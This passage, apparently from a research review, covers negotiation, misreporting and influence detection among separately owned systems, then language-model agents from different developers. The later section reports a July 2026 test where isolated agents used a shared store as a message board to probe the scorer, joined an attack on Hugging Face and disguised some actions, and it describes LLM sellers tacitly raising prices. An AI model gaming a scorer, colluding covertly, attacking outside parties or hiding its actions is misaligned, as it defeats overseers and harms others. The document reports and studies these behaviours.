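None of this is a reason to think that the systems have experiences. The 2014 handbook calls a system's knowledge "subjective" because it depends on the system's own perspective, as two cameras on opposite walls record different views of one crowd. Esterle and Brown warn against attributing thought to things that merely respond to their environment, such as forest fires. "Functional self-monitoring" would describe the category more accurately.

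In the review's chart of topics, research on a system's knowledge of itself had only weak links to the rest of the field, so it was largely separate from research on the decisions this knowledge is supposed to improve.

In 2023 Lewis, Marcenaro and colleagues reported advances in self-awareness for computing systems that control physical equipment. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) describes EMERGE, a European project on groups of very simple agents. The project aims for "collaborative awareness", in which the agents combine their local states into a shared picture and work together without protocols fixed in advance. That would suit the railway and the shop, which have no common protocol, but the paper describes EMERGE's goals, not its results.

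In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed systems that explain their own behaviour. They consider this a more advanced goal than giving people insight into a system's decisions from outside. A self-model could provide the material for these explanations, but only in the terms it contains. For example, if its self-model had no term for wind, a car at Pomona might have correctly reported where it saw the ball and why it turned without mentioning the wind.

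## Negotiating between conflicting goals and unreliable partners

A self-model records what a system can give up. When two systems compete for the same resource, they also have to agree on how much each gives up. Suppose a tenant's car charger and the landlord's heat pump share a house's 10-kilowatt (kW) electricity connection. The charger needs at least 2 kW, and its preferred level is 8 kW. The heat pump needs at least 3 kW, and its preferred level is 6 kW. The preferred levels add up to 14 kW, which is more than the connection can supply, but the minimums add up to only 5 kW, so an agreement is possible.

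### What the two sides have to exchange

Each device needs to know the other's goal, its minimum need and the concessions it could make. A figure such as "2 kW" is ambiguous, because it could mean an average over the night or a level the charger needs at every moment. In *A Generic Holonic Control Architecture for Heterogeneous Multi-Scale and Multi-Objective Smart Micro-Grids*, Frey, Diaconescu and colleagues (2014) therefore defined a goal by its range of acceptable values, the devices or places it covers, and the time during which it applies. The charger's goal might be 2 to 8 kW, at the charging point, in every minute until seven in the morning. Two goals conflict only if their ranges are incompatible and they overlap in both place and time.

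A system also has to decide how much to reveal. In 2014 Bellman and colleagues distinguished the model a system keeps of itself from the model it shows its neighbours, and asked whether the model it shows should contain as much as needed or as much as possible. Sharing more information makes it easier to find a good arrangement, but it can weaken the bargaining position of the system that shares it. If the heat pump learns that the charger would accept 2 kW, it has no reason to offer more than its spare 4 kW.

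Both sides must also mean the same thing by the same word. In their 2021 review, Bellman and colleagues gave the example of "shooting", which is desirable in a robot football match but an emergency for a rescue team. A system that moved from football to rescue work with its vocabulary unchanged would treat a gunshot as a good outcome.

Some exchanges work without a common language. The same review describes a customer in a Budapest bakery who speaks no Hungarian, so he points to what he wants and holds out a handful of coins for the baker to choose from. Bellman and colleagues suggested designing the surroundings of technical systems so that the systems can interact this way. In the house, both devices could monitor the electricity meter and reduce their power when the total passes 10 kW. But the meter can't show that the tenant has to leave at six, and the bakery method relies on the baker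 taking no more than the price.

### Three ways to share 10 kilowatts

Let x be the charger's power in kW, so that the heat pump gets 10 − x. If each device's utility rises evenly from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its wish, then

charger's utility = (x − 2) ÷ 6

heat pump's utility = (10 − x − 3) ÷ 3 = (7 − x) ÷ 3

Only values of x between 4 and 7 make sense, because the heat pump would have more power than it can use below 4 and less than it needs above 7. Three common rules give different values in this range.

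| Rule | Charger | Heat pump | Charger's utility | Heat pump's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utility | 5.33 kW | 4.67 kW | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Largest product of the utilities | 4.5 kW | 5.5 kW | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Largest total utility | 4 kW | 6 kW | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The equal-utility figure comes from setting the two formulas equal and solving for x. Maximising the total favours the heat pump, because an extra kilowatt adds a third to its utility and only a sixth to the charger's. The rule in the middle row is the Nash bargaining solution. The product (x − 2)(7 − x) ÷ 18 is highest halfway between 2 and 7, so the rule gives each device its minimum and splits the remaining 5 kW equally.

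The Nash rule has an advantage for devices with different owners because it does not need their utilities to share a common scale. If the charger's maker used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every product would be 100 times as large and the best split would still be 4.5 kW. The same change would alter the results of the other two rules, with the largest total giving the charger 7 kW and equal utility cutting it to about 2.1 kW.

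But the tenant and the landlord have conflicting interests in the choice of rule, since the tenant does best under equal utility and the landlord under the largest total utility. The devices can't settle this by calculation, so someone has to choose the rule before they start.

### Why honest reports can't be assumed

All three rules rely on what the devices report about themselves. Suppose the charger reports a minimum of 4 kW instead of 2. Under the Nash rule, the reported minimums leave 3 kW to split, so the charger gets 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 kW and the heat pump gets 4.5. The charger's real utility rises from 0.42 to 0.58, while the heat pump's falls from 0.83 to 0.5. Within this range, the charger gains half a kilowatt for every kilowatt by which it exaggerates its minimum.

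This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer may add a safety margin to the minimum, or a charger that learns from its reward may, through trial and error, start making higher claims because they bring more power.

If the heat pump responds by claiming a minimum of 5 kW, the split returns to 4.5 and 5.5, and neither device gains anything. If they then claim 5 and 5.5, their claimed minimums exceed the 10 kW available and the negotiation fails, although 5 kW would be enough for both.

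Which false report benefits the charger depends on the rule. Under equal utility, falsely claiming a minimum of 4 kW raises its share from 5.33 to 5.71 kW. Under the largest total, that claim gains it nothing, but understating its wish can help. If the charger claims to want only 4.9 kW, each kilowatt seems to add 1 ÷ 2.9 = 0.34 to its utility, slightly more than the heat pump's 0.33. The charger is therefore served first and gets 4.9 kW instead of 4.

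### Direct negotiation, mediators and prices

In a direct negotiation, the devices exchange offers and gradually make concessions. The charger might start by asking for 7 kW and the heat pump by offering it 4 kW. If each concedes half a kilowatt per round, they meet at 5.5 kW after three rounds. If the charger concedes only a quarter of a kilowatt per round while the heat pump still concedes half, they meet at 6 kW after four. Neither device has to disclose its minimum, but a device gets a better deal by conceding slowly, and if both do so, they could still be negotiating when the car has to leave.

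A mediator receives both systems' reports in confidence, applies an agreed rule and announces the split. In 2021 Bellman and colleagues preferred that systems negotiate among themselves, with a third party where necessary to secure a good result for the whole. Their Brain Patch, the agent that gets to know an unfamiliar system, could take this role. A mediator saves time and protects secrets, but a system can still deceive it by reporting a false minimum, just as it could deceive the other system in direct negotiation.

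Prices can make some exaggeration expensive. Frey and colleagues describe PowerMatcher, in which devices send bids for electricity up a tree of programs that add the bids together. A program at the top calculates a price, and each device sets its power according to that price and its own bid. In another system, DEZENT, suppliers and consumers negotiate prices within half-second intervals. If a kilowatt-hour is worth 10 cents to the tenant and 20 to the landlord, the tenant's charger would have to overpay to take power from the landlord's heat pump. With only two bidders, though, each can influence the price by misstating its demand, and the split may reflect the owners' wealth as much as their needs.

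Systems that meet repeatedly can also take turns. Bellman and colleagues (2014) described trust as a system's willingness to let another go first if it can expect the same treatment later. They listed several policies. Under a "selfish gene" policy, no system gives up any of its objectives, so the charger would keep requesting 8 kW and the heat pump 6 kW, and they would never agree. Under "never starve anyone", no system may fall below a minimum level of activity. Under a third policy, each system in turn takes everything.

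A mixture of the last two would give the charger 7 kW in one hour and the heat pump 6 kW in the next, with the other device getting the remainder each time. The charger would average 5.5 kW. With evenly rising utilities, alternating is no better than a constant 5.5 kW, but it would help if a device worked more efficiently at high power. Alternating is also riskier, because the tenant might drive away after the first hour and leave the heat pump without its turn.

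### Holonic designs

Arthur Koestler coined the word "holon" in 1967 for something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of something larger. The house, for example, contains the charger and the heat pump and is itself part of a district. Ada Diaconescu and her colleagues use this idea to organise negotiations on several levels, so that no controller has to deal with every device.

In the design by Frey and colleagues, each holon has a software layer, which they call a membrane, between its inside and the outside. The membrane translates goals, for instance from "comfort" into a temperature and from a temperature into an amount of power. It also splits goals, as when a district's limit becomes a limit for each house, and resolves conflicts between outside goals and those of the residents.

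If the district asks the house to use 7 kW instead of 10, the membrane could apply the Nash rule again and give the charger 3 kW and the heat pump 4. If the district asks for 4 kW, the house has to refuse or switch off one device, because the devices' minimums add up to 5 kW. Frey and colleagues let a house accept or decline without giving reasons, so the district doesn't learn which appliances the house has or when anyone is at home.

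The parts of a holon can coordinate through hierarchy, stigmergy or collaboration. In a hierarchy, one controller gathers information and issues directives, which suits a single authority. In stigmergy, the parts read and change a shared resource, such as a schedule, without addressing one another. This works with very large numbers of devices, but the devices may all react at once and cause oscillations, as the lamps in the concourse did. In collaboration, the parts negotiate directly, which Frey and colleagues recommend for competing authorities.

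Diaconescu, Tomforde and others generalise the approach in their 2016 paper, *Goal-oriented Holonics for Complex System (Self-)Integration*. Their holons exchange requests and replies about goals. The district holon would request a reduction in power, and the house holon would determine how to achieve it. They argue for this design with examples from existing complex systems.

The design depends on two things that the station concourse lacks. In the 2018 paper by Bellman and colleagues, every system has the same kind of interface for describing its status and changing its goals, but the shop's camera was not built with one. A holon also needs someone to set goals for the whole, as a district's administrator does, and nobody does this for the railway and the shop together.

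### A simulated house and district

Frey and colleagues tested their design in a simulated electricity grid. One house had six rooms, six heaters and five lamps. The devices coordinated by stigmergy, each publishing on a schedule how much power it would use, for how long, and whether it was flexible. A flexible lamp could drop from 100 watts to 30 when the load was high, and a flexible heater could lower its target temperature. The researchers added a simple mechanism to prevent the devices from all reacting at once.

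The house began with a limit of 800 watts. When the residents switched on several inflexible lamps, the heaters reduced their consumption and the house stayed within its limit. The house then lowered its limit to 200 watts at the district's request, enough for a single heater. The heaters arranged to run at different times, and their average total consumption met the new limit with a small error.

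In the last phase, the researchers simulated a cold spell. The residents did not allow the temperature to fall below a minimum, so consumption rose sharply. Frey and colleagues regarded this as correct because it followed the residents' preferences. The result also shows that a house keeps its agreement to save power only until that agreement conflicts with a more important goal.

The second simulation had a district of eight similar houses under a hierarchy. An administrator lowered the district's limit step by step, and the houses complied until about 800 seconds into the run, when the limit became too low for them to meet. The administrator did not have to control any device in a house to find out how far the district could adapt.

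This is good evidence that two forms of coordination can work together on different levels, which was the purpose of the test. Frey and colleagues stated that their results neither validate the architecture nor measure its performance. The negotiation was very simple. A house could accept or decline an order, but it couldn't offer a smaller reduction or ask for something in return. They left out one form of coordination, collaboration, which is the form they recommend for competing authorities. One team programmed every controller, and no house misreported its flexibility.

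### Trust communities, testing and forgiveness

A system that can't rule out false reports can choose its partners by their record. In *Trusted Community*, Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues describe how agents that strongly trust one another form an organisation, managed by one of its members, to increase their own utility. The researchers developed it for desktop grids, in which people lend one another computing power. An agent on each computer decides whose work to accept and where to send its own.

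The agents try to achieve a high speedup, which is the time a task would take on their own computer divided by the time they wait for a valid result from another agent's computer. If a task takes 60 minutes on an agent's own computer and 20 on a partner's, the speedup is 3. If one partner abandons the task after 20 minutes and another then completes it in 20, the speedup is only 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. If the first partner had refused immediately, the agent would have lost very little time.

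The usual remedy is reputation, which agents gain by completing tasks and lose by failing. Agents refuse to work for anyone whose reputation is too low. But an agent with a good reputation can start to cheat and still get help for a while. If it has a score of 0.9, loses 0.1 per failure and remains acceptable above 0.5, it can fail four times before the others refuse to work for it. Members of a trust community instead promise to complete one another's tasks, and the community's manager can expel a member after a single breach.

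*Using Trusted Communities to Improve the Speedup of Agents* (Klejnowski, Niemann and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 agents, some of them selfish or free-riding. The simulation ran 20 times each with reputation alone, a single community, and any number of communities. A single community raised the average speedup, and allowing several raised it further. Persistently uncooperative agents became isolated and had to process their own tasks. However, the results varied widely from run to run, with and without communities.

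The method assumes that checking a result takes far less effort than producing it. This is true of many computing tasks, but less true of a claim like "I need at least 4 kW". Mutual testing, in which systems keep checking that their partners work as they should, can help here. The heat pump could ask the charger to run at 3 kW for a minute. If the charger keeps charging, its claim is false, but it could pass the test by switching itself off on purpose.

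Reputation systems also normally need a central database, which separate owners may not want to entrust to anyone. Edenhofer, Tomforde and colleagues proposed a decentralised alternative modelled on the scent ants use to recognise nestmates. Each agent carries marks from past interactions that it cannot remove or forge. They showed a potential benefit in simulations of a computing grid.

Strict exclusion is also risky. *Enduring Institutions and Self-Organising Trust-Adaptive Systems for an Open Grid Computing Infrastructure* warns that trust can break down so badly that a community can no longer cooperate. This could happen if a network fault made many honest members miss their deadlines at once. Forgiveness gives excluded systems a way to rejoin. According to the 2018 summary by Bellman and colleagues, combining trust and forgiveness can improve reliability and reduce overhead, and researchers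 have applied this combination to communication in wireless sensor networks.

How long the others should exclude a system for lying depends on how much it gains from a lie and how often they detect one. Suppose a lie gets the charger an extra kilowatt for an hour, and it gets half a kilowatt less while it is excluded. If the others detect every lie, exclusion has to last more than two hours to outweigh the gain. If they detect only half, it has to last more than four, and honest systems excluded by mistake also lose twice as much.

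### False reports and influence detection

The detection method of Rudolph and colleagues is particularly vulnerable to false reports, because a system usually learns another's configuration from that system. In their 2021 review, Bellman and colleagues judged that standard technology can handle most security problems of self-integrating systems, but they listed attacks on influence detection as unsolved. Encryption and digital signatures can prove that a message came unaltered from the shop's camera, but the camera may still not be pointing where the message claims.

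False reports can hide one system's influence on another. When the railway's camera watches the west doors, its reward is 10 or 40, depending on which way the shop's lamps face. If the lamps spend half the time in each position and the shop reports them correctly, the mutual information between report and reward is 1 bit. If the shop replaces half of its reports with coin tosses, the reports are right 75 per cent of the time and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits. If it replaces them all, the mutual information falls to zero, even though the lamps still dazzle the camera.

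A partner can also fake an influence by reporting invented settings. The coffee kiosk could install a device that counts passengers and reports "setting 1" when the concourse is full and "setting 2" when it is empty. The reports and the railway camera's reward would both vary with the crowd, so the device would appear to influence the reward even when compared with a notional camera. Because the railway's camera adds only the highest-ranked setting after each round, the invented setting could also displace a real one.

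A partner can do the most damage once the camera relies on it. With honest reports about the lamps, the camera earned 35 a minute on average. If the shop starts reporting the opposite of the truth, the camera always turns to the dazzled place and its average drops to (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5, below the 25 it earned without any reports.

A consistent lie does only temporary harm, because the camera goes on learning. After enough bad minutes, it would associate each report with its opposite and return to 35. To keep doing harm, an attacker would have to switch between truth and lies each time the camera adjusted. Sending nothing is a simpler attack, because the affected system waits for its partner's current decision before it acts. A silent partner can stop it altogether unless the wait has a time limit.

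Some defences don't require proof of a lie. The railway's camera could keep the estimates it made before it included the shop's reports, and go back to them whenever its average reward falls below 25. That would limit the loss but not prevent it. The railway's camera can also sometimes see where the shop's camera is pointing and compare this with the report. It can't check a factory several kilometres upstream this way.

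Trust scores are less useful than they could be because researchers have mostly given each partner a single number. Bellman and colleagues wanted separate assessments of aspects such as reliability and collusion. A camera could deliver every message on time but send false reports of its direction, and a single score would not separate the two.

### The roadmap on trade-offs and language

The 2021 review set three landmarks for trade-offs between systems and three for language. The table compares these landmarks with the nearest demonstrations, all of which are older than the roadmap.

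| Landmark | Nearest demonstration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs 1: reasoning takes several agents' goals into account | The simulated house of Frey and colleagues weighed the district's limit against its residents' comfort | People had set the priorities in advance |
| Trade-offs 2: self-optimisation works across several agents | The cameras of Rudolph and colleagues learned to include one another's settings | The cameras had compatible goals and reported honestly |
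| Trade-offs 3: systems relax their requirements in negotiation and reach a common plan | Simulated houses lowered their power limits on request | The houses could only accept or decline |
| Language 1: a fixed vocabulary for one field, with arbitrary names for new patterns | Frey and colleagues described every goal by range, place and time | The controllers named nothing new |
| Language 2: systems work out what a new term is for and add it to their vocabulary | Developers at Pomona identified the wind that had disturbed the robotic cars | People did it, not the cars |
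| Language 3: several agents combine and link their terms | The house controller translated orders from the district into limits for its own devices | Engineers had programmed the translation |

The first two landmarks on trade-offs are the closest to being met, at least in simulation. The third is the most important for systems with different owners, but it is much harder because both sides have to make concessions they could have refused. The later EMERGE project could also be relevant to the language landmarks if it achieves its aims.

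In their 2021 roadmap, Bellman and colleagues said that research on self-integration had already incorporated direct negotiation and mediation. That is true if "negotiation" includes accepting or refusing a request, which the simulated houses and the agents in the desktop grid did while running. Price-based systems such as PowerMatcher go further because every device's bid affects the result, but their designers fix the form of the bids and the rule for setting the price. Mediation by a Brain Patch and bargaining over relaxed requirements remain proposals in the roadmap and the papers it builds on.

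A small experiment could test the third landmark. Two teams would each build one device without seeing the other's software, connect both devices to a supply too small for both, and let either device misstate the minimum it needs. The teams would measure how often the devices reach an agreement, how long it takes, and how much an honest device loses to a dishonest one.

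## AI agents deployed by different developers

Companies already run something close to the proposed experiment with two teams and two devices when they deploy language-model agents that encounter other companies' agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, chooses actions towards a goal stated in ordinary language. It can open web pages, change files, set prices or write to other agents. Its behaviour depends both on the developer that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and on the company that deploys the agent, which writes its instructions and decides which tools it may use.

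### Where the agents meet

The best figures come from GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. Anyone can propose a change to a project by submitting a pull request, which others review before the project's maintainers accept or reject it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures that AI products leave in their texts and account names. They identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents. A different AI product reviewed the code in 45,269 of them. OpenAI's Codex had written about 70 per cent of these, and Copilot was the most frequent reviewer. The number of such cases rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third.

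Such encounters made up only 1.6 per cent of the agent-written pull requests, though the count is a lower bound because not every agent leaves a reliable signature. Two products can also run on the same underlying model, so a review across products isn't always one across developers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 84 per cent had either no recorded review or reviews by agents alone. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone 1,316, and both 4,034.

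*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes shopping agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which use websites made for people, and business agents such as Amazon's Rufus, which answer customers' questions. The designers of both kinds assumed that their agents would deal with humans. Bansal and colleagues expect the two kinds of agent to deal with each other directly, and built a simulated market to study this. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer.

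This bias couples sellers that never communicate. Suppose one seller's agent replies in two seconds and another's replies in five with a better offer. The slower seller loses most of its sales. If the faster seller's computer becomes overloaded, those sales return. The slower seller's records show both changes but not that the other seller's agent caused them.

### Whether organic computing has taken them up

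Researchers in organic computing don't appear to have applied the concepts of interwoven systems, influence detection or self-integration to language-model agents from different developers. None of the twelve titles in the 2025 SISSY programme mentions language models, and neither do the titles of the eleven full papers in the main track of that year's ACSOS conference (IEEE, 2025). The papers could still discuss language models in their text, and the 2026 conference listed language models in self-adaptive systems among its themes. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey with a research roadmap, shows that researchers in the neighbouring field of self-adaptive systems had taken up generative AI by 2025.

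The concept of an interwoven system would fit AI agents deployed by different developers. The workshop's call for papers describes an interwoven system as one that combines traditionally engineered systems, self-adapting systems and human systems. A GitHub project with test programs, coding agents and human maintainers has all three.

Most research on the risks from many interacting AI systems comes from another group of researchers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a long report on these risks, led from the Cooperative AI Foundation. None of its more than forty authors wrote any of the organic computing papers discussed so far. The two groups seem to have little contact, although organic computing researchers have studied since 2014 how separately built systems disturb each other, and the AI systems that the other group studies now do this.

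### Four sellers on four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the experiment closest to this subject, simulated a market with four sellers, each run by a language model. The models were the cheapest from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each product cost 1.00 to make. In every period, each agent received a table showing all four prices and its own sales and profit for the last 20 periods, along with a short plan and a short lesson it had written the period before. It then set a new price. The agents could not send messages and were instructed only to maximise long-run profit.

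If each seller charges its most profitable price given the others' current prices, all four end up at 1.33. If they acted as one monopoly, they would charge 2.05. Lee scaled profits so that 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50.

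| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because most of their runs drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying. Averaging the single-model results would not have predicted the results in mixed markets. Markets with both Gemini and Claude came closer to monopoly profits than markets with only one of them, while markets with Claude and GPT did far worse than Claude-only markets and rarely settled. This is emergence in the sense used in organic computing, and it depends on which models share a market.

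In the mixed markets, DeepSeek usually earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and then lowered its price, but it settled higher than the other two models that tended to settle. This kept prices up across the market, while its competitors sold more at slightly lower prices.

The differences between models are well supported, since a gap of 19 settled runs to none is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of mixing models is less certain. Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lee calls the drop in the market with one of each model significant, but after his correction for making seven comparisons, none of the mixing effects passes the usual 5 per cent threshold.

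Keppo, Li and colleagues found clearer effects in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using two sellers run mostly on one open model from DeepSeek. Two patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The rise fell to 10 per cent when one agent was told to consider only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to data on its competitor's prices. Against a seller controlled by Q-learning, the method used in the simulated cameras, the rise was 2 to 8 per cent. But it was still 21 per cent when a large version of the model was paired with a small one. Differences between agents therefore don't reliably prevent high prices, and their effect depends on the kind of difference.

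### Cooperation between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheap ones, played every game against one another and against themselves, five times per pairing. The other nine, which were more powerful, played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move.

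Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the models faced different opponents and most models adjust to their opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2 and 1 per cent of the time in those cases, so its low rate doesn't depend on its opponents.

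*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a card game in which players win or lose together, see every hand but their own, and can give each other only a few hints. Teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-mini players scored in between. The finding is preliminary, but it differs from earlier results for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which do much worse with unfamiliar partners. Models trained on human text may already share enough conventions to cooperate, which would ease the vocabulary problem in the 2021 roadmap.

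In each of the four studies, a single team wrote the instructions for every agent. Even where the models came from different developers, no two agents had different owners with private information to protect.

### Isolated agents that found one another

An incident in July 2026 shows how quickly an unplanned coupling can develop. OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They all installed software from the same internal store, which nobody had explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents found traces of others there and began using the store as a message board. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

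Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked.

METR's evidence is unusually detailed because its investigators had about 1,300 complete transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. They acknowledged that some activity was missing from their data and that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read so much text. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions.

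All the agents came from one developer, so they were not an interwoven system in the sense used here. The incident is therefore not evidence of how agents from different developers would behave, but it is a clear case of implicit integration becoming explicit. A shared resource first let the agents affect one another, then notice one another, and finally divide up work.

Researchers who study self-integration generally treat this as progress, since they want systems to find partners that their designers didn't foresee. Here the owner wanted the agents not to find such partners. The traces in the store were enough for the agents to discover one another, so they needed neither a reward signal nor a disclosed configuration. OpenAI needed a way to detect the coupling, but its separate scores for each agent could not have provided one, because an agent could receive the same score whether it solved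 its task alone or got help.

### What agent protocols provide

Agents meant to communicate increasingly use common protocols. Bansal and colleagues list several, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open software, launched A2A as one of its projects on 23 June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025).

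The Agentic AI Foundation describes four objects that A2A standardises. Suppose a traveller's agent is booking a hotel room. It first reads the Agent Card of the hotel's agent, which lists that agent's identity, capabilities and address, and explains how other agents can prove their identity to it. The traveller's agent then opens a Task, a unit of work with its own number, state and history. The two agents exchange Messages, which can contain text, files or structured data. The task produces an Artifact, in this case the booking confirmation.

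This covers much of what self-integration needs at the start. Like a wrapping, an Agent Card describes a resource in a form that a program can search. It spares the traveller's agent the experiments that a Brain Patch would need but, like a wrapping, is only as good as its author makes it. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes negotiation among its aims, meaning agreement on a format such as text or files. Agents can haggle over the room's price in their messages, but A2A doesn't specify how to divide a scarce resource or check a claimed minimum.

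*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* defines a protocol that lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools, a principle called opaque execution. This makes the protocol acceptable to competing companies, and it supports interoperation rather than integration.

A2A does not detect indirect influence. Its listed operations send and stream messages, retrieve, list and cancel tasks, and fetch an Agent Card. None of them reports an agent's performance or estimates what affects it. The slow seller in the earlier example could have a perfect Agent Card and complete every task correctly without detecting that a competitor's speed was reducing its sales. A2A also works only between agents that are set up to communicate, and the shop's lamps affected the railway's camera before either owner had any reason to connect the two systems.

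### A usable reward and a visible setting

Influence detection might fill this gap. No one seems to have published a test of it on language-model agents, so the comparison below is analysis, not a reported result. Rudolph and colleagues' method needs a local reward, another system's disclosed configuration, random variation in that configuration, and behaviour that stays the same while samples accumulate.

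A seller has a good local reward because it can measure its profit after every period. A coding agent has a coarser reward, since its pull request is either accepted or not. A shopping agent may have no local reward, because if a customer asks for "a quiet hotel near the station", nobody may ever record whether the room was quiet. Bansal and colleagues could calculate how well their agents served customers because they had invented the customers and their preferences.

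The reward must also be hard to falsify. The agents in OpenAI's test spent days looking for ways to get a passing score without doing the task. If an agent can influence its own score like this, the score may no longer have much to do with the goal, and a dependency measure identifies only what affects the score. Somebody other than the agent therefore has to measure the reward.

An agent's configuration is harder to define than a camera's, which consists of pan, tilt and zoom. It could mean the agent's model, instructions and list of tools, which its owner usually keeps private and seldom changes, or its actions, which change all the time. Actions are the better choice for detection because other parties can often see them. A posted price is ideal because it is a single public number. A review in plain language must first be sorted into a few types. The review agent CodeRabbit already does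 this by labelling its comments, for example as a potential issue, a refactoring suggestion (code that works but could be better organised) or a nitpick.

Asking agents to disclose more than this could create legal trouble, because two sellers that exchange their settings, as cameras can do harmlessly, may be forming a cartel. Keppo and colleagues point out that the US Department of Justice, in its case against RealPage, targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate. In their own results, prices rose more when both sellers had full data, which supports the concern.

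Disclosed records can also be false. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale and without any owner asking them to.

### Too little variation

The hardest requirement to meet is random variation. Language models draw each word at random from a range of likely ones, but they can still set the same price every time. All four of Lee's models used the same standard randomness setting, yet Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases each.

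After period 30, Claude changed its price in only 3 per cent of periods, or about five times in the remaining 170. In two fifths of cases, it never changed its price again. A dependency measure cannot detect the influence of a constant price, although that influence is strong in this market. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its own to 1.50, the profit of each of the three falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

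The changes that do occur are responses to other sellers. In the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek each cut their price about half the time or more after a competitor newly undercut them. Prices therefore fell together, and a seller's profit could correlate with a competitor's price because both reflected the same price war. Lee measured these reactions with a regression, which estimates how much each price moved when a competitor's had been lower in the previous period. He could do this because he had many separate runs to pool, whereas a real seller has only its own.

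An owner could instruct its agent to vary its price as an experiment. This would cost almost nothing as long as the others keep charging 2.05, because under Lee's demand formula a seller that alternates at random between 2.00 and 2.10 earns the same on average as it would at 2.05. Each competitor's profit would move between 0.193 and 0.208, which is easy to detect in a simulation without other disturbances.

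But competitors react to a seller's random price cuts as if they were deliberate, whereas a camera's random turns only spoil some pictures. Even in settled markets, Claude cut its price after 18 per cent of new undercuts. If that rate held, ten undercuts would have about an 86 per cent chance of provoking at least one cut, and the experiment could start a price war.

### Behaviour that doesn't stay the same

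In the camera experiments, a window of 3,000 samples was enough. The booksellers' programs changed their prices once a day in 2011, and at that rate 3,000 samples would take more than eight years to collect. Lee's whole simulation lasted 200 periods. On GitHub, the 45,269 reviews across products were spread over 10,345 projects, or about four per project.

Few agents would stay the same for that long. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small "Mini" models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 and 6.3 in GPT-5. (His figure of a 33-fold decline compares a Mini model with a still smaller Nano.) Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that moves its agent to a newer model may change how the agent treats every partner, and Affonso wrote that no current deployment framework tracks or guarantees this behaviour.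 The company could at least note the change in an Agent Card, so that others would know when to discard their old samples.

Behaviour can also change within a single encounter. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Samples from the first nine rounds would not have shown this change. Similarly, observing Claude Opus 4.6 with a partner that always cooperates can't show how it responds to a defection. Predicting its behaviour from the partner's previous action would help, but only if the record contains enough defections.

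### Who could run the test

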